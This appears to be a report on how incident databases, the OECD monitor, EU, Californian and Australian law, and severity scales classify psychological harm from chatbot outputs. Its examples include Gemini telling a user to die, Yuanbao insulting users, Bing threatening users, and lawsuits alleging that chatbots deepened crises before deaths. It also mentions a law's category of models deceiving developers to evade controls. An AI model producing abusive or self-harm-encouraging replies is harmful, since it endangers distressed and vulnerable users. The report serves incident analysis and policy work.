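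Some of the text in these cases may not look harmful. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who discussed philosophy with ChatGPT before his death. His father says the conversations led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for threats would not have flagged either word, and the count can't show how the conversations affected him.

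Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that tests of single replies miss this kind of harm. They used 18 reported cases to generate 2,160 scenarios in which a simulated user grew steadily worse. Four language models replied, and a fifth rated 37% of the classified replies as making further harm more likely. But the fifth model rated each reply without the earlier conversation, so the ratings can't show how effects build up. The simulated users' symptoms also followed preset stages, so the study can't show that bad replies made anyone worse.

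Cause is harder to establish after a long conversation than after an outburst. If someone's mood collapses minutes after a message, the timing suggests that the message caused it. Over months, a chatbot may have deepened a crisis, or a deepening crisis may have driven the person to the chatbot, or both. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing, according to PolitiFact, that he showed risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use. Earlier risk factors make other causes more plausible, but they don't rule out the chatbot, since encouragement would most endanger people who have them.

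The two sides in the Gavalas case disagree about what happened and why. Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. His father's lawyers say the chats triggered no self-harm detection and no human stepped in. Both could be right, because a chatbot can give a hotline number without alerting anyone. The full chat logs should settle some of this, including who first mentioned suicide. If Gemini did, some of its messages might meet the definition of an unprompted abusive output after all.

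The court decisions reported so far don't settle what caused any of these deaths. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that a California judge coordinated the ChatGPT cases, a procedural decision, because they share questions of law and fact. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, and her estate claimed that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, a judge let his own estate continue a separate suit, but The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the dispute was over whether the family could sue in two courts. Google and Character.AI settled several families' suits in January 2026 without admitting liability.

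OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court, but at least one incident database already records harm from a chatbot as fact. In OECD's *Google Sued After Gemini AI Chatbot Allegedly Encourages Suicide and Violent Acts*, software labelled Gavalas's death an AI incident because the chatbot's interactions with him "directly led to harm", although the summary describes only what his family alleges.

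## How do incident databases and reporting laws classify such an output?

Incident databases and reporting laws both classify AI failures by the harm they cause, but the laws set a much higher threshold. Databases collect failures so that others can learn from them, and including minor ones has little downside. Because reporting laws require companies to notify a regulator, legislators have mostly reserved them for deaths, injuries and comparable damage. The message that told Vidhay Reddy to die has a database entry, but it would almost certainly not meet the reporting thresholds in European and Californian law.

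### Labels in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database lists the message as Incident 845, *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query*. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, builds this public catalogue from news reports and other public sources. The entry dates the event to 13 November 2024, links to Reddy's conversation and cites two news stories. Software also classified the entry using a list of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It filed the message under "Exposure to toxic content", named the AI as the main cause and marked the intent as unintentional.

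These labels describe the message and leave out its effect on Reddy. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presents a tool that applies the same list, and points out that the list covers types of risk rather than types of harm. "Unintentional" means that the outcome was unexpected given the goal being pursued, whether or not the user provoked the output.

The AI Incident Database gives identical labels to *Tencent's WeChat-Integrated Yuanbao Chatbot Reportedly Insulted User During Coding Debug Request* and *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*, although the users behaved differently. Jianghan asked Yuanbao to fix some code. Marvin von Hagen, one of the people Bing's chatbot threatened, had published its built-in rules and, according to a Time article in the entry, had decided to test its limits. These labels don't separate unprompted abuse from abuse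 that a user tried to provoke, so anyone who wants to count unprompted cases would have to read the reports behind each entry.

The entries aren't a good way to count victims either. The Gemini entry lists Reddy and "Gemini users" as harmed, though its two news stories concern one message to one person. The Yuanbao entry lists Jianghan, WeChat users and RedNote users, though RedNote was only where he posted his screenshots. The Bing entry includes Microsoft and OpenAI, which presumably suffered bad publicity rather than distress.

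### Five questions for each case

Human editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out their current rules, dated 1 October 2026. It defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask five questions about each case. The table applies these questions to Gemini's message, Yuanbao's insults in January 2026, and Yuanbao's obscene New Year image in February 2026.

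| Question | Gemini | Yuanbao, January | Yuanbao, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is an AI system identifiable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the AI help cause the harm? | Yes | Yes, if there was harm | Yes, if there was harm |
| Is there harm or credible near harm? | Probably, as Reddy was scared for over a day | Unclear, as the coverage doesn't describe a lasting effect | Unclear, as the coverage describes only frustration |
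| Is the evidence adequate? | Yes: a shared conversation, an interview and Google's statement | Yes for the insults: screenshots, a recording and Tencent's logs | Yes for the image: press coverage and Tencent's apology |

All three cases easily pass four of the questions, so whether they count as incidents depends on harm. The guide counts psychological harm and doesn't require it to be severe. Even brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify, but a user's annoyance isn't enough. The guide's advice on chatbots says that a reply is not automatically an incident "merely because it is false or offensive". It advises editors to look for something more, such as repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury, or a chain of events that nearly led to harm.

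Reddy told CBS News that the message had left him deeply shaken, which is clearly more than annoyance. Whether it amounts to "psychological injury" is harder to say because the guide doesn't define the term. If it means a diagnosable disorder, Reddy's fear doesn't qualify. But the guide counts even a brief injury to reputation, so it would be odd to exclude a day of fear, and Incident 845 probably qualifies.

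The January Yuanbao case is weaker because its entry describes the insults, the apology and Tencent's check of its logs, but no effect on Jianghan. The Star reported that Tencent apologised for a "bad experience", a phrase that could also describe a minor technical fault. Two insults within two hours could just about count as repeated harmful interaction. An editor who disagreed could file the case as an "issue", the database's term for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

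The database still lists it as an incident, which isn't necessarily a mistake. The event happened nine months before the current version of the guide, and the guide's rules are defaults that editors can depart from. Editors also record allegations without deciding whether they are true, which is why the database's titles contain words like "allegedly" and "reportedly".

Under the guide, an event is near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. The February image does not qualify merely because the man could have sent the obscenity to his relatives without noticing it. It would qualify if he had been about to send the picture to his grandmother and his wife had grabbed the phone.

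If a safety filter deletes a death threat before the user sees it, the guide would normally treat the event as contained, with no incident to record, because a built-in safeguard worked. But in one of the posts in the Bing entry, Seth Lazar invites people to watch the chatbot threaten him and then delete its message. He had already read the threat by then, so the deletion couldn't have prevented any distress.

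Users can also submit "variants", which don't need press coverage. The database groups an event under an earlier incident as a variant if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Another programmer who received a similar insult from Yuanbao could submit the exchange. The New Year image would fit less well as a variant, because an image generator may produce an obscenity for different reasons than a coding assistant produces an insult.

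### The OECD's definitions and its monitor's labels

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The listed harms include "injury or harm to the health of a person", violations of human rights, and harm to property or communities. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The labels on the OECD's website don't always match these definitions.

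The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) specifies that harm to health includes psychological harm. Its proposed definition of a serious incident requires a death, serious harm to health or similarly grave damage of another type. The paper leaves open what makes harm "serious" and notes that each jurisdiction may decide differently.

Under these definitions, Gemini's message was an incident if a day of fear counts as harm to health. If it doesn't, the message was still a hazard, because the same words could plausibly have harmed a reader who was already suicidal. Based on the known facts, it wasn't a serious incident. However, Perset and Aranda write that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. A fault that sent death wishes to a thousand people might count as serious even if each person recovered within days, though they don't say how many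 people would be enough.

The monitor labels each Yuanbao event an "incident". The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction*, which covers the January insults, lists psychological harm and says the insults "directly caused harm to the user by offensive language". This treats the offensive language as proof of harm, which the AI Incident Database's guide specifically warns editors against doing.

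For the February image, the OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* lists both psychological harm and harm to human or fundamental rights, on the grounds that the image violated the man's "personality rights", including his reputation, his rights over his portrait and his claim to personal respect. The claim about respect is reasonable, but the image could have harmed his reputation only if other people saw it and thought less of him. Jianghan could have made the same complaint about respect in January, so the extra label isn't evidence that the February case was worse. It may only reflect how the news articles described each event.

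Other entries have similar problems. For Feiya, the app that compared a father's new clothes to funeral clothes, the OECD monitor lists psychological, economic and reputational harm. It describes the emotional harm as "indirect" but says two sentences later that the malfunction "directly led" to it. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) states that users got harmful replies "even with standard interactions" and suffered psychological harm as a result. Microsoft disputed that standard interactions had produced the replies, and nobody measured whether users were psychologically harmed.

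Much of this follows from how the software classifies events. As of September 2025, a news service supplied clusters of articles, and an OpenAI model filtered out those that seemed unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger model then classified the rest, article by article, as incidents, hazards or unrelated events, and each event received the most common label among its articles. Another model wrote the summary and chose the harm types, using at most three articles. The method doesn't include contacting the user, so the software's only information about distress is what journalists wrote.

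A language model used news coverage of a screenshot to classify Yuanbao's output as having caused psychological harm, and the OECD doesn't verify the articles. Each entry carries a notice that its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so it would be wrong to cite the classification as an OECD finding.

The OECD has also designed a form that would let people report incidents themselves. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists its 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory items include the type of harm, with "psychological" as an option, and the severity, which ranges from hazard to disaster. Submitters can identify themselves as users of the system or as people affected by the incident, and can add steps to reproduce it. Reddy could have used such a form to describe his fear in his own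 words, which the monitor's software can't obtain unless a journalist asks him. The monitor's own severity field mostly concerns physical harm.

### Psychological harm as a category that came and went

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have classified incidents in the AI Incident Database by the harm they caused. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as broken bones, lost money or damaged cars, is material, so an outsider can observe it and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, which includes psychological harm, can't be observed directly, though its consequences sometimes can.

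They illustrate the difference with a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker could see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which a child who didn't cry might also suffer. A month later, no test could confirm that the video had upset the child, as an X-ray could still confirm a broken arm.

CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others might see emotional distress for the fans or the referee. People would probably disagree about the Jianghan case too.

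CSET's first scheme, from 2021, recorded psychological harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* shows that annotators found it in 18 of about 100 incidents, and harm to physical health or safety in 17. The scheme also counted harm that nearly happened, so some of the 18 may not have caused anyone distress.

The second edition, which Hoffmann and Frase describe, dropped psychological harm as a category. It records only three types of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The researchers chose these because they were fairly common in the database, interested policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. They acknowledged that psychological harm also mattered and said a later edition might add it.

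The scheme counts any bodily injury as tangible harm, so a delivery robot that scraped someone's ankle would qualify. Gemini's message could at most count as detrimental content, which is an intangible harm, and the scheme would have no category for Reddy's fear. But intangible harm can lead to tangible harm. If Reddy had paid for therapy, the bill would have counted as a financial loss, and if he had injured himself, the injury would have counted as physical harm.

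MIT's AI Incident Tracker at first had no category for psychological harm, a gap that came from CSET's scheme and was later closed. The version that Mylius described in April 2025 used that scheme to rate the severity of ten types of harm. Five were tangible: injuries, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five were intangible: privacy violations, unequal treatment, toxic content, and harm to people's rights or to democracy.

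The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Before these additions, an abusive message fitted under toxic content, but a user's distress had no category of its own. Each category has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a negligible rating for psychological harm can mean either that the user was barely upset or that nobody asked about the user's distress.

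### How reliable are the tracker's ratings?

A language model produces the ratings. In Mylius's version, a model first summarised each incident and listed the harms, then rated their severity in a separate step using only that list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong classifications. Separating them should help with chatbot abuse, where headlines tend to be dramatic, but it can't recover facts missing from the reports.

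Spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-level scale. Errors were more common in categories that depend on interpreting words than in those with numbers, such as financial loss. Psychological harm wasn't yet a category, but rating it depends on interpretation, so its error rate could be higher than 20%.

The tracker's current page is more positive, saying that the software agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article with the details is forthcoming. But if experts often disagree about psychological harm, as CSET's annotators did about intangible harm in general, the software could match that level of agreement and still be unreliable. The page doesn't give a separate figure for psychological harm, which would settle the question.

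### What the law requires

Reporting laws don't cover most of the incidents these databases record. The table covers a single message like Gemini's in two cases, one where it frightens an adult for a day and one where the reader seriously self-harms soon afterwards. Australia's law is about removing abusive material, so its row shows whether the regulator could act on a complaint.

| Law | Threshold | Frightened for a day | Serious self-harm |
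|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health or other listed harms | No | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, or certain security and control failures | No | Almost certainly not |
| California's SB 243 | No reports of single incidents | No | No, but the user might be able to sue |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | Material probably intended to cause an adult serious harm | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

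#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, "serious harm to a person's health", irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Perset and Aranda reproduce this definition, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024.

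A day of fear is hard to describe as serious harm to health. A suicide attempt would meet that description, and the word "indirectly" means that the user's own decision to act wouldn't automatically rule out the message as a cause. But it would be difficult to show that the message contributed at all.

An abusive output could also qualify as a serious incident under the Act if it breached an EU law obligation that protects fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require the breach to be serious, whereas the OECD's definition of a serious incident does. An insult from a malfunctioning chatbot doesn't establish such a breach. The monitor's label for the New Year image wouldn't establish one either, since it refers to personality rights and doesn't identify any EU obligation.

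The Act's reporting duties also apply only to some providers. One duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission published draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents under this duty in September 2025. The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The timing makes little difference to a case like Reddy's, because a general homework assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

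A separate reporting duty has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. These could include the model behind a popular chatbot. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and explicitly includes serious harm to mental health. A developer following the code would have up to 15 days to first report such harm, or 10 days for a death. One abusive message could therefore require a report if it probably contributed to a suicide or a severe mental illness, but not if it only frightened someone.

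#### California

California has two relevant laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. As enacted, the law lists four types:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
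- death or bodily injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)
- death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophic risk materially greater

Psychological harm alone isn't on this list. Even a suicide after an abusive message would probably not qualify, because a chatbot that gives an abusive reply and then goes back to answering homework questions would be hard to describe as out of control. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the same definition applies.

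SB 243 is much closer to the subject. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Replika clearly fits. A general assistant might too, depending on what it can do, though the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

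A companion chatbot that told a user to die would produce the kind of content the protocol is meant to prevent, but the law doesn't require operators to report each failure. From July 2027, they must file an annual report that describes their protocols and states how often they referred users to crisis services. An unprompted "Please die" to someone who had shown no sign of crisis would appear in that count only if it triggered a referral.

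The law lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. One abusive message might not be enough to win, because the operator could argue that a single failure of a proper protocol isn't the same as having no protocol.

#### Australia

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gives the fullest legal definition of when distress becomes harm. It lets adults complain about abusive online material to the regulator, eSafety, which can order its removal. The material must be menacing, harassing or offensive, and an ordinary reasonable person must conclude that somebody probably intended it to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult.

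Under the Act, serious harm includes serious harm to mental health, whether temporary or permanent. This covers serious psychological harm and serious distress, but not ordinary emotional reactions such as mere distress, grief, fear or anger. Duration doesn't decide whether harm is serious, so a week of panic attacks could qualify even though months of mild irritation wouldn't. Reddy's fear, as he described it, sounds more like an ordinary reaction to being told to die.

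Intention is the bigger obstacle for unprompted outputs. A reasonable person who saw only the text "Please die" might conclude that somebody wanted to hurt Reddy, but would probably change their mind on learning that a chatbot had produced it by malfunction. The test concerns the likely purpose of the material, not its results, so even a subsequent suicide attempt wouldn't establish intention.

The Act has a separate, less demanding test for children. The material must be likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate the child, but there is no need to show serious harm to mental health. A chatbot that told a fourteen-year-old she was too stupid to be worth the electricity could well seriously humiliate her. But the test also requires that somebody likely intended the material to affect a particular child, so a random malfunction probably wouldn't meet this test either.

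## How should a severity rating weigh psychological harm?

A severity rating scores how bad the harm from an incident was or could have been. Reporting laws mostly set a single threshold of "serious" harm, but people sorting hundreds of incidents need finer grades. Most existing scales are poorly suited to psychological harm because they focus on deaths, money and physical damage.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

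Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, proposed rules for deciding when an AI incident should trigger an international response. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is this type of incident within the rules' scope?
3. Does it call for immediate escalation, as the theft of a dangerous model would?
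4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it cause, and how severe was it?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Is the harm irreversible?
8. Was it a near miss or a warning of something worse?

They then tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude Code, large numbers of non-consensual sexual images made with Grok, two Russian influence operations, and psychological harm from chatbots. Two led to a milder alert, including the AI agent's public attack on Scott Shambaugh. They discarded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

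The psychological case nearly failed to qualify for escalation. Despite reports of hospitalisations and deaths, it scored no higher than level 3 in any single category of harm, one level below the threshold. Gomez and colleagues blame the severity scales, which have no adequate category for psychological harm. Regulators already regard such harm as severe, since the EU's code of practice treats serious harm to mental health as reportable.

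Their case concerns long-term chatbot use with no single triggering event, so it doesn't test how the criteria handle sudden abuse. It also relies on a figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That looks too low for all three together, since OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning about twice as often as signs of psychosis or mania. More importantly, the figure counts users who showed signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

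Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy would probably not lead to action under these rules, because it was one message, its known effect lasted little more than a day, and nothing irreversible happened. A rater could argue for an alert under the last criterion, because the same words might have reached someone in crisis.

### A rubric with no place for fear

A closely related scale helps to explain the level 3. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasons and change their minds. Their rubric has five levels and the same ten categories of harm as Mylius's early version of the MIT tracker, none of them psychological. Three of the categories look like this, slightly shortened:

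| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor profanity and slurs |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or falsehoods affecting thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement affecting thousands |
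| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Breakdown of society |

Under this rubric, one suicide and 99 suicides would both be level 3. Gemini's message fits poorly under toxic content, because it was much worse than minor profanity but the higher levels apply only when thousands of people are affected. The rubric suits its purpose of comparing risks to whole societies. It would be a poor way to sort complaints about chatbots, because nearly all would get the same score.

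The missing category may have affected the experts' answers. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, came eighth when they chose the risks that concerned them most but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may care about things the rubric doesn't fully capture, or that the rankings may differ because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could name any risk as a concern.

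Adapting another category isn't a good solution either. The rubric also left out harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights category, and the experts found this difficult.

### Grouping incidents and watching the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period, then rating the group as a whole. The shared cause could be the same model, similar behaviour in different models, or similar users and settings. The psychological case they describe was escalated because of this grouping.

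Reports of sudden abuse are easier to group than reports about months of conversation, because each abusive message has a time and an exact wording. The insults that several Yuanbao users reported in January 2026 clearly belong together, because they came from one chatbot during one kind of task. Gemini's message should not be added to that group, because it came from another company's model 14 months earlier and its only similarity to the Yuanbao insults is that the user had been polite.

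They also recommend monitoring for unusual changes in the rate of abusive replies. Suppose a chatbot sends 300 million replies a day, and on an average day three of them are abusive. If abusive replies occur independently, six or more will occur by chance on about one day in 12, but 12 or more on only about one day in 14,000. An alarm set at 12 abusive replies a day would almost never go off by chance, but a faulty update that made abuse ten times as common would trigger it within a day.

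The same alarm would not go off if the chatbot abused three people every day for years. Someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and Gomez and colleagues warn that if no one else does, developers will set their own baselines. Developers hold nearly all the data but have little incentive to report what they find. They can also see an abusive message without knowing how it affected the user.

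### How people judge severity

Social media companies have had to rank harmful content for much longer than AI companies have. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 52 people, 40 of them professionals in areas such as moderation policy and mental health. Each participant sorted 20 types of content from most to least severe and explained the order. One type, suicide promotion, included urging people to kill themselves.

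The researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity. The last column of the table applies the dimensions to Gemini's message.

| Dimension | What tended to make harm seem worse | Gemini's message |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Being the target and not just a viewer | Reddy was the target |
| Intent | Malice, though opinions differed on how much it mattered | No evidence of any |
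| Agency | Having had no choice | He had asked only for homework help |
| Experience | A rater's own history with that kind of harm | Varies between raters |
| Scale | More victims or more attackers | One known recipient |
| Urgency | A need to act fast to prevent further harm | High while the fault could recur |
| Vulnerability | Victims such as children | A 29-year-old adult |
| Sphere | No agreement on whether public or private was worse | Private |

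Participants also discussed the medium, and 27 thought images or video worse than text.

Intent is the dimension that transfers least well to AI. Gomez and colleagues considered it but left it out because responders can rarely establish it early. International health rules similarly apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Intent may change how much an insult hurts, but a rater can account for that by recording the user's distress.

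Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe. One ranked physical harm above emotional harm because it is "most measurable and proximate", but being easy to measure doesn't make a harm worse. Many people would choose a broken finger over a week of panic attacks. Another participant complained that people underplay emotional harm.

For a larger survey, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant judged 33 of 66 types of content. For each type, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it, how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

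In every country, the sums of money rose roughly exponentially from the least severe type to the most severe. By this measure, American participants put child exploitation imagery at almost 15 times the severity of clickbait, but on the five-point scale they rated it less than twice as severe. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the scale's upper limit hides the difference. The money questions could also exaggerate it, if people tend to think in multiples when they name sums. Still, treating the steps on a severity scale as equal would be a mistake, because six insults at level 1 would then outweigh a suicide at level 5.

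Participants in different countries agreed most about the extremes of severity and disagreed more about the middle. The rankings of self-injury depictions and the sexualisation of minors each differed by up to 45 places out of 66 between countries. Participants in Turkey ranked harassment as relatively severe, while those in Egypt ranked it relatively low. Each type of content had only about 100 ratings per country, so some of this variation is noise. But an insult from a chatbot probably belongs in the middle range, where countries disagree, so a company that rates such insults worldwide should say whose judgement its scale reflects.

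These studies measure how bad content seems to people who imagine it, not how it affects people who receive it. They are most useful for deciding which facts a rating should include.

### Scales for bad advice

Recent work on testing chatbots for mental health includes severity scales. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) uses one with five levels. The worst level includes any reply that encourages self-harm, so "Please die" would belong there.

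But that scale rates the harm that could follow if the user acts on the response, which makes sense for advice but not for insults. A user can't act on being called a stain on the universe, and obeying Yuanbao's "Get lost" would only mean closing the app. A separate scale covers how likely the user is to act. Its top level, above 80%, is for a "direct, urgent, authoritative instruction with no alternatives". The wording of "Please die" comes close to this, but hardly anyone who asked for homework help would obey it, so a sensible rater would choose a much lower level.

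*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) rates chatbot behaviours, such as playing down a user's symptoms, on scales from 1 to 10. A 10 for playing down symptoms means the chatbot did so repeatedly or explicitly. One blatant failure and a dozen subtle ones can therefore get the same score, though the difference matters when rating abuse.

### What a day of fear costs in health

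Health economists compare illnesses using disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Multiplying the weight by the time spent ill gives the amount of healthy life lost. In the Global Burden of Disease study, moderate anxiety disorder has a weight of about 0.13, so a year of it counts as losing about seven weeks of healthy life.

The study doesn't list a weight for a fright. If Reddy's day of fear was about as bad as a day of moderate anxiety disorder, he lost roughly three hours of healthy life. A 20-year-old who dies might lose 60 years, equivalent by this measure to nearly 170,000 such days of fear.

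A single fright should get a low rating, but even a tiny risk of death would matter a lot. Suppose 100,000 people received a message like Reddy's, each was afraid for a day, and one young person died because of the message. The death would account for more lost health than all the fear combined. Nobody knows whether the real risk is anywhere near one in 100,000, and that uncertainty affects the total more than any imprecision in measuring fear.

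Disability weights also cover only health. A child who receives sexual messages from a chatbot and isn't upset by them has lost no healthy life, but most people would still call the chatbot's behavior a serious failure. The weights are useful for checking whether a severity scale is wildly out of proportion, but they shouldn't replace the scale.

### What exactly should the rating measure?

A database should score realised and potential harm separately. If a rating counts only realised harm, it depends on which user happened to receive the output. The fault that frightened Reddy could have produced the same words for a suicidal teenager. Counting only potential harm ignores what the actual user went through. Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical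 industries, distinguishes between learning from past incidents and holding companies accountable for them. Potential harm is more useful for learning and realised harm for compensating a victim, and people will use the same records for both.

A rating based on potential harm has to specify how bad a case to imagine. The worst imaginable case is no use, because almost any reply could push somebody into crisis. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues reported days of suicidal thoughts after a chatbot left key information out of a résumé. If that outcome set the standard, every careless résumé would rate as high as a message telling the user to die. The typical case isn't much better, because the typical reader of "Please die" would recover quickly, and the rating would miss the danger to readers who wouldn't.

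Raters could take a workable middle course by imagining the message reaching 1,000 of the product's users and rating the worst effect its content could be expected to have on any of them. By OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, one or two of those users would show signs of suicidal planning. "Please die" would rate very high because it encourages what those people may already be planning. A missing line in a résumé would not rate very high, because it would hurt someone badly only through an unlucky combination of circumstances. The number 1,000 is arbitrary, but stating it would at least mean that raters were judging the same scenario.

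Raters also have to decide what counts as one event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) describes a similar problem with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record one incident or a separate one for each family. For chatbot abuse, the simplest solution is to rate the harm to each person and record the number of people affected. Ten insults to the same user should count as one case, rated higher for repetition because their effects build on each other. If ten users each receive one insult, the record should show ten people harmed at a lower level.

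Gomez and colleagues want severity scores to account for who was affected. They point out that the same content can do very different damage to different people, and that some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness. Adjusting for vulnerability makes sense when scoring potential harm if a product has many young or distressed users, but it shouldn't raise the score for realised harm. If a frightened child can't sleep for a week, the score already includes the lost sleep, and adding points for her age would count her vulnerability twice.

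### Reasons to keep ratings low

Many reports of psychological harm can't be verified. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some from a parent, sibling or partner of the person affected. Raters agreed 99.5% of the time on whether a report involved self-harm. They agreed 83.8% of the time on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. So raters reading the same report may agree about what happened to the person but disagree about what the chatbot contributed.

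When a report of psychological harm can't be verified, the severity rating should state that uncertainty rather than be lowered because of it. If a user reports a month of panic attacks and nobody can check, the harm should be recorded as "severe, low confidence". Calling it mild would also be a claim about the user that the evidence doesn't support.

Counts can also be inflated. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the OECD's monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Most were reports of actual self-harm, the resulting lawsuits, or composite stories about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. One composite story was based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show suicidal signs, which isn't an incident. A death in 2024 could also reappear in 2025 as a lawsuit.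 Some of the rise may still be real, because the share of US adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled to 32% over about the same period. Before adding up ratings, an analyst should merge reports of the same event and remove reports that don't describe an incident.

The most serious worry is that high ratings for distress would draw attention away from deaths. An investigator who spends the morning on rude replies has less time to investigate a suicide. This would be a problem if all cases were in a single queue sorted by one number, especially if many small scores could add up to a large one. A separate queue for deaths and serious injuries would mostly solve it. Much of the work on abusive messages also consists of searching logs and testing a model, which doesn't require the people who interview bereaved families.

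### Reasons not to rate them too low

The calculation with disability weights shows why a low average effect isn't fully reassuring. If one reader in 100,000 is in mortal danger, reviewing 50 complaints will almost certainly not reveal the danger. However, no publicly known death appears to have followed a single unprompted message from a chatbot. The risk is plausible enough to justify a high score for potential harm, but not for harm that has happened.

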